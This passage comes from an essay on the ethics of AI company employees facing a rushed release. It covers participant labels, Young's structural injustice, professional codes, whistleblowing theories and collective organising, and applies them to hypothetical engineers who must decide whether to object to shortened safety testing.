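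Acting together reduces the danger to each person because, as Abdalla points out, a company can easily fire and replace two protesters but would struggle to replace 2,000. Some danger remains, since Google fired 50 people who acted together. Small protests can also succeed if the participants are hard to replace. Nine engineers delayed the air gap because the company couldn't easily build it without them. Pretraining teams are small and their skills are rare, so A and a few colleagues could probably delay a release that hundreds of support staff could not.

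A group of workers can demand more than a delay. The Maven campaigners won a public pledge, but Google remained free to drop it. Staff with the same influence today could ask for terms that are harder to reverse, such as an outside evaluator who can publish test results, or a clause in their contracts letting them refuse military work. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' survey worked for a company that already had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use.

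## Do these distinctions tell an AI worker what to do?

That policy told staff in advance which work they could refuse. Most AI workers have no such rule and must decide for themselves, usually before the work has hurt anyone. Philosophers distinguished active, passive and reluctant participants from resisters mainly to judge people after they had acted. To see whether the distinctions also help someone choose, suppose that after the hospital attack the imaginary developer starts on a more capable model and plans to release it in five months. Tests for dangerous abilities will take ten weeks, but the schedule allows only six. A, B, C and D still work there.

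### What each label implies

| Worker | About blame | About the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, active | More than a passive colleague who is otherwise alike | Nothing, until we know whether the aim is a good one |
| B, reluctant | Less, if pressure explains why B stays | Look for a way out, or for a reason that makes the work right |
| C, passive | Depends on what C could have learned and changed | Find out what the new model may be able to do |
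| D, a resister inside | Less for the release, and none just for being a member | Keep objecting, though the label doesn't tell D how far to go |
| E, a resister who left | None for later work, but some perhaps for earlier work | Very little, though E could still help others |

The labels are most useful to B and C, because they describe something each person has left unresolved. B believes one thing and does another, and C hasn't asked an obvious question. A's label doesn't help by itself, because a surgeon also contributes directly to a project and shares its aim, and we couldn't advise A or the surgeon without knowing whether the project is good. D's label may even do harm if D starts to see resisting as an identity and stops asking whether it works.

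### How the labels can mislead

One worker can fit several labels in the same week. D is an active participant when training the new model to refuse requests for help with hacking, a project D wants to succeed. D is also a resister when arguing against the release date, and a passive participant when staying quiet as the sales team calls the model the safest on the market. The best reply is to label acts instead of people, but that doesn't tell D whether to stay or leave, because resigning would end all three roles.

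Anyone who uses the labels also assumes that the project is harmful, which A disputes. The new model hasn't hurt anyone, and A expects it to cure diseases. One can reply that imposing a reckless risk is wrong even if no harm follows, but A will deny that the risk is reckless. It is better to resist an act that A and B can both recognise as wrong now. If the company has promised customers that it will complete its tests but plans not to, D can resist that plan without proving that the model will kill anyone. The labels can't settle the larger complaint of people who think that nobody should build such a model at all.

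A third worry is that the labels reward symbolic dissent. If staff get credit for being resisters, the easiest way to earn it is to post concerns on the company forum. So we should judge an objection by what the worker could reasonably have expected it to change, and by what she does if it changes nothing. Such posts can still be useful, though, because they can show silent colleagues that they are not alone.

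Finally, the labels don't reflect the size of a contribution. A and H, the junior enthusiast, both count as active participants. A rough ranking of contributions may be enough to assign blame, but a decision depends more on what the person's next choice would change. That may have little to do with their place in the ranking, as when only C can repair the cluster.

### Does judging engineers protect their employers?

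The most political objection is that talk about individuals distracts people from companies and governments. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025), Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado make this case about people who use AI. They complain that critics shame students and artists for using chatbots, while companies attach a short warning to an unreliable product and leave users to check its answers. They argue that public debate has limited room, so moral arguments about individuals often displace political arguments about regulation.

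Something similar could happen to workers. After the hospital attack, the developer might dismiss B for careless code, send everyone on an ethics course, and keep the process that let executives skip the tests. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster finds four common barriers to responsible work on AI: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of systems into modules, and company culture. An ethics course might weaken the belief in neutrality, but it wouldn't give workers any power over release dates.

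One important difference between workers and users is that a company acts through its workers. The tests stopped early, for example, because an individual executive stopped them. Blame can also help a political campaign. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* points out that campaigners against sweatshops mobilised ordinary shoppers more easily by blaming Nike and similar companies. But this example supports blaming powerful organisations more than it supports blaming junior engineers.

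We can also ask whether the company gave the worker a fair task. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose four tests for the duties attached to a role. A duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example is an engineer whose company tells them to deliver on time when this conflicts with making the product safe. If the developer puts D "in charge of safety" but allows six weeks for ten weeks of tests, D cannot fulfil the duty, and it conflicts with meeting the deadline. When the tests remain unfinished, the person who set D's duty bears more responsibility than D. An inquiry that names an engineer should therefore also name whoever set the deadline and identify the rule that permitted it.

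### Young's four considerations

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to decide who should act without first deciding who is to blame. The main example in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother on low pay who can't find a home she can afford. Her trouble comes from high rents, low wages and many people's ordinary choices, though no landlord or estate agent wrongs her.

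Young called this structural injustice, and thought that everyone whose actions contribute to it shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea is less controversial than collective blame, but it leaves open which principles assign the duties. Young offered four considerations for assigning them.

| Consideration | Question | At the developer |
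|---|---|---|
| Power | Who can influence the process? | The executives, then A |
| Privilege | Who gains from the way things are? | J, who has valuable unvested shares |
| Interest | Who has a stake in changing it? | Patients, and staff who fear a catastrophe |
| Collective ability | Who can act effectively with others? | B's team, which meets every day and is hard to replace |

The distinctions suit the race between developers quite well, since engineers, investors and customers all keep it going while mostly doing what people in their position normally do. They suit the six-week schedule less well, because particular executives chose it. There is also no rule for how much each distinction should count. Patients have the strongest interest in safe models, but it would be odd to expect more of them than of J, who is paid to build one.

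Young also set blame aside because she thought that people are liable only for harm that wouldn't have happened, or would have been smaller, without them. This is close to the Absolution Principle, which Ludwig's gang of ten example counts against, and *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* rejects it too. So Young's considerations can help an engineer decide what to do while the argument about blame continues, but they don't show that nobody is to blame.

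### Professional codes and private rules

Professional codes give more specific instructions. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, requires members to report signs that a system might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, though the code warns that careless reports can do damage. Members should take extraordinary care to identify risks in machine learning systems. The code of the IEEE, an international engineering society, requires members to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

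The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the clause closest to D's problem. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

These codes bind most AI staff only weakly. Nobody has to join the ACM or the IEEE to train a model, and an engineer whom the ACM expels can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence. Licensed engineers have more reason to worry about rules like the NSPE's, but very few software engineers hold a licence. The American council that sets the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it.

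Companies' own codes may be no better. Ruster cites a 1999 study of the thousand largest American firms, in which Weaver, Treviño and Cochran found that companies readily adopted ethics codes but varied widely in how far they put them into practice. Still, D can cite a published code in a meeting, and executives may find it harder to dismiss than D's opinion.

Some people set their own rules. Ruster quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in a 1947 letter that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Wiener shared the letter with other scientists so that they could decide for themselves.

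Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, sets out more detailed rules for his own work on software that uses AI models. He won't publicly share unfinished AI projects until he is confident that their benefits are large. He also won't work on anything likely to directly displace many workers until welfare systems seem likely to become much stronger, or until regulation or new analysis eases his concern. He accepts that this rules out self-driving cars for now, which he regrets because so many people die on the roads.

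Matuschak's second rule is useful because it describes what would have to change before he dropped it. B could write a similar rule, such as "I won't work on a model unless the schedule allows time for the tests." But Matuschak chooses his own projects, while B would have to persuade a manager or risk losing the job.

### Preventing harm or keeping out of it

When an employer ignores an objection, the worker has to decide whether to take it outside. The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known conditions for doing so, four of which Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, lists:

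- the company's product or policy will do serious harm to its employees or the public;
- the employee has told her immediate supervisor;
- she has exhausted the internal procedures, going to the board if necessary and possible;
- she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.

For De George, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and the evidence helps to make it a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he thinks the duty also depends on how likely whistleblowing is to succeed and how it would affect the whistleblower. These conditions assume that an employee needs a good reason to report a problem outside the company, usually because she owes the company some loyalty. Ronald Duska argues that she owes it none, because she and the company are only exchanging labour for money.

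D told the executives about the unfinished tests last time but never went to the board. On De George's view, D should go to the board before going to the press. But this condition needs an exception for urgent cases. Otherwise, a company could avoid exposure by making its internal procedure slower than its release schedule.

Whistleblowers can suffer terribly for speaking out. Novakovic describes Jeff Morris, who spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with advisers who were harming elderly customers. He went to the media in 2013, and his disclosures helped bring about a royal commission. Morris lost his job, his family left him, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. De George would probably not have required him to accept all that. Awkwardly, this implies that the more harshly a company punishes whistleblowers,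 the less its staff have a duty to do. The answer is to protect whistleblowers better, since demanding more sacrifice from them would reward the company's cruelty.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thinks De George's approach misses the point of much whistleblowing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified about it only after the shuttle broke apart and its seven astronauts died, so he couldn't have been trying to save them. In Davis's view, the duty to speak out comes from complicity. An employee must speak out when she believes her company is doing something seriously wrong and her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. A defender of De George can reply that Boisjoly might still have helped prevent the next accident.

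The two accounts give different answers about the developer. De George's applies most clearly to D, who has the evidence and might prevent harm. Davis's applies at least as clearly to B, whose code will be part of the model. E no longer works there, so on Davis's account E can't be a whistleblower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the same would be true of Edward Snowden, which many people find hard to accept. B might also seem able to escape the duty by resigning quietly, although B's code would stay in the model. Each account leaves out people the other includes, so a worker who meets the conditions of either has a reason to speak. Her risks and chances of success affect how strong that reason is.

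A third approach treats reporting as an ordinary part of working in an organisation. In *Speaking Truth to Power*, Jing explains that Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see wrongdoing as a failure that members should help the organisation correct. This fits D, whose job is to find dangers. Jing objects that this approach relies on the organisation already being open and working well. The developer has ignored D once, so D can't assume that another report through the same channel will be enough.

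### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. If leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains. But a complaint often has more force when the person making it could leave and the organisation would mind losing them.

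Suppose, with invented numbers, that four more weeks of testing would cost the developer $20 million and losing an engineer would cost it $3 million. If the executives think there is a 10 per cent chance that B will resign over the tests, the expected loss from overruling B is only $0.3 million. If eight engineers object and each seems 90 per cent likely to leave, the expected loss is 8 × 0.9 × $3 million, or $21.6 million, so finishing the tests is cheaper.

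B's residence permit is therefore an excuse, but it also weakens B's objections, because the executives know that B can't easily leave. J's unvested shares weaken J's objections in the same way. Either could gain influence by getting an offer from another employer, even if they would prefer to stay.

Hirschman thought loyalty can help by keeping people from leaving before their complaints have had time to work. But if the executives are sure D will never leave, they can ignore D's advice while praising D's commitment.

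He also observed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move a child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, E has left the developer but still depends on hospitals that its models might endanger, so E has a reason to keep speaking.

### Is there a duty to organise?

If eight engineers can achieve what one can't, perhaps B has a duty to look for the other seven. According to the philosopher Susan Erck, Young holds that individuals have a responsibility to join with others and organise collective action to change the conditions behind an injustice. B can ask other engineers to join, and asking may achieve more than B expects, even though B can't make anyone agree.

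The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behaviour can depend heavily on small differences in how many people each member wants to see act first. Suppose five engineers consider signing a letter that asks for the full ten weeks of testing. One would sign alone, and the others would sign after one, two, three and four colleagues had done so. All five sign. If the second engineer waits for two signatures instead of one, only the first signs. An executive who sees one name on the letter may conclude that nobody else cares, though all five want the tests finished.

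A conditional pledge solves this problem because no one has to sign first. Each engineer privately tells someone they all trust how many others must sign for them to sign too. In the second case, the answers are none, two, two, three and four. If all five sign together, each has four co-signers, which is enough for everyone, so the letter goes out with five names.

So workers do seem to have a duty to find out whether colleagues share a serious concern and, if they do, to help them act on it. This duty is strongest for people who risk least by organising, such as an engineer with savings and other job offers. B may reasonably sign a letter that someone else circulates. A worker who asks four colleagues and finds none interested has done what this duty requires, but she still has to decide about her own work.

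Organised engineers can also be wrong, and nobody elected them. A's team could unite to demand an earlier release. It is therefore better to organise around a demand that outsiders can check, such as completing a published list of tests. If staff at rival companies made the same demand, executives would also find it harder to argue that a competitor would skip the tests.

### Six questions

A worker can use what remains of the four labels by asking about a particular decision:

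1. **Contribution:** What will my work make possible over the next few months?
2. **Authority:** What can I decide, delay or put in front of someone who can?
3. **Knowledge:** What do I know that the people deciding don't, and what could I easily find out?
4. **Cost:** What would I and the people who depend on me lose if I refused, and how could I reduce that loss?
5. **Alternatives:** What else could I do, and what would happen to this work if I did it?
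6. **Joint action:** Who shares my concern, and what could we do together?

An AI worker can answer these questions before any disaster happens and without deciding what kind of member she is. By answering the second question, someone who has only posted a complaint will see whether it reached anyone who could act on it. The answers will also often show that a schedule, a contract or a law needs changing.

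Here is how B and D might answer.

| | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Training code that the new model needs | Safeguards and tests, and a reputation that reassures customers |
| Authority | None over the release date, but some over how the team checks its code | Writes the test report, and can refuse to call it complete |
| Knowledge | Weak points in the code | What the company skipped last time, and what six weeks will leave out |
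| Cost | The job, the residence permit and perhaps the family's home | Some unvested shares, though D could soon find other work |
| Alternatives | Another employer might sponsor the permit; a replacement would probably write similar code | D could work for an outside evaluator; a replacement might sign anything |
| Joint action | Four colleagues on the training code | The rest of the safety team, and B's colleagues |

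### What B should do

Some steps make sense for B on almost any view, because they could help and risk little. B should report the weak points in the code to the safety team, start applying for other jobs this week, and join a conditional pledge if a colleague will run it. B should also check whether a replacement would be more careless.

People will disagree about whether B should keep writing code in the meantime. Suppose finding another sponsor takes four months. The release is five months away, so B would do most of their work on the model before leaving. Someone who thinks that taking part matters in itself may say that B's circumstances can't excuse so large a contribution, and that B should ask for other duties now, even at some risk to the job. Someone who judges only by results will ask whether B's refusal would delay anything, and may tell B to keep working and use the time to persuade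 colleagues to sign the letter. A third person might agree that the work is wrong and still think that no one should ask a parent to risk the family's home. More facts about the permit or the replacement could narrow the disagreement, but the three also differ on how much harm a person may do to strangers to protect a family.

### What D should do

D has more authority than B and less to lose, so we can ask more of D. D should write to the executives that the tests need ten weeks, list the tests that a six-week schedule would leave out, and refuse to sign a report that calls the work complete. If the executives don't change the schedule, D should take the list to the board. D should do this soon, while a delay is still easy, and should ask the rest of the safety team to sign too.

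If the board also refuses, D can go to a regulator before going to a newspaper. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) separates reports made inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities and to the public, and finds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. A regulator can demand the test results without publishing details that might help criminals. The law also protects D better there than it would protect B.

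Whether D has a duty to go that far depends on how dangerous the new model seems, and careful people could read the same early results differently. Some might think the hospital attack justifies a warning. Others might reply that this is a different model with better safeguards, and that D would be asking a regulator to act on a guess.

They could also disagree about whether D should stay after losing a second time. If D's safeguards still stop some attacks, leaving would give up a real benefit. But customers may trust the model partly because D works there, and the executives have now learned twice that they can overrule D without D quitting. It would help D to decide now what would count as failure, and to tell a colleague who will hold D to it. D might choose to leave after one more release with unfinished tests, or only after a full year in which no test result changed what the company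 did. The second rule would give D more time to do some good, but it would also let the company benefit from D's reputation for another year.
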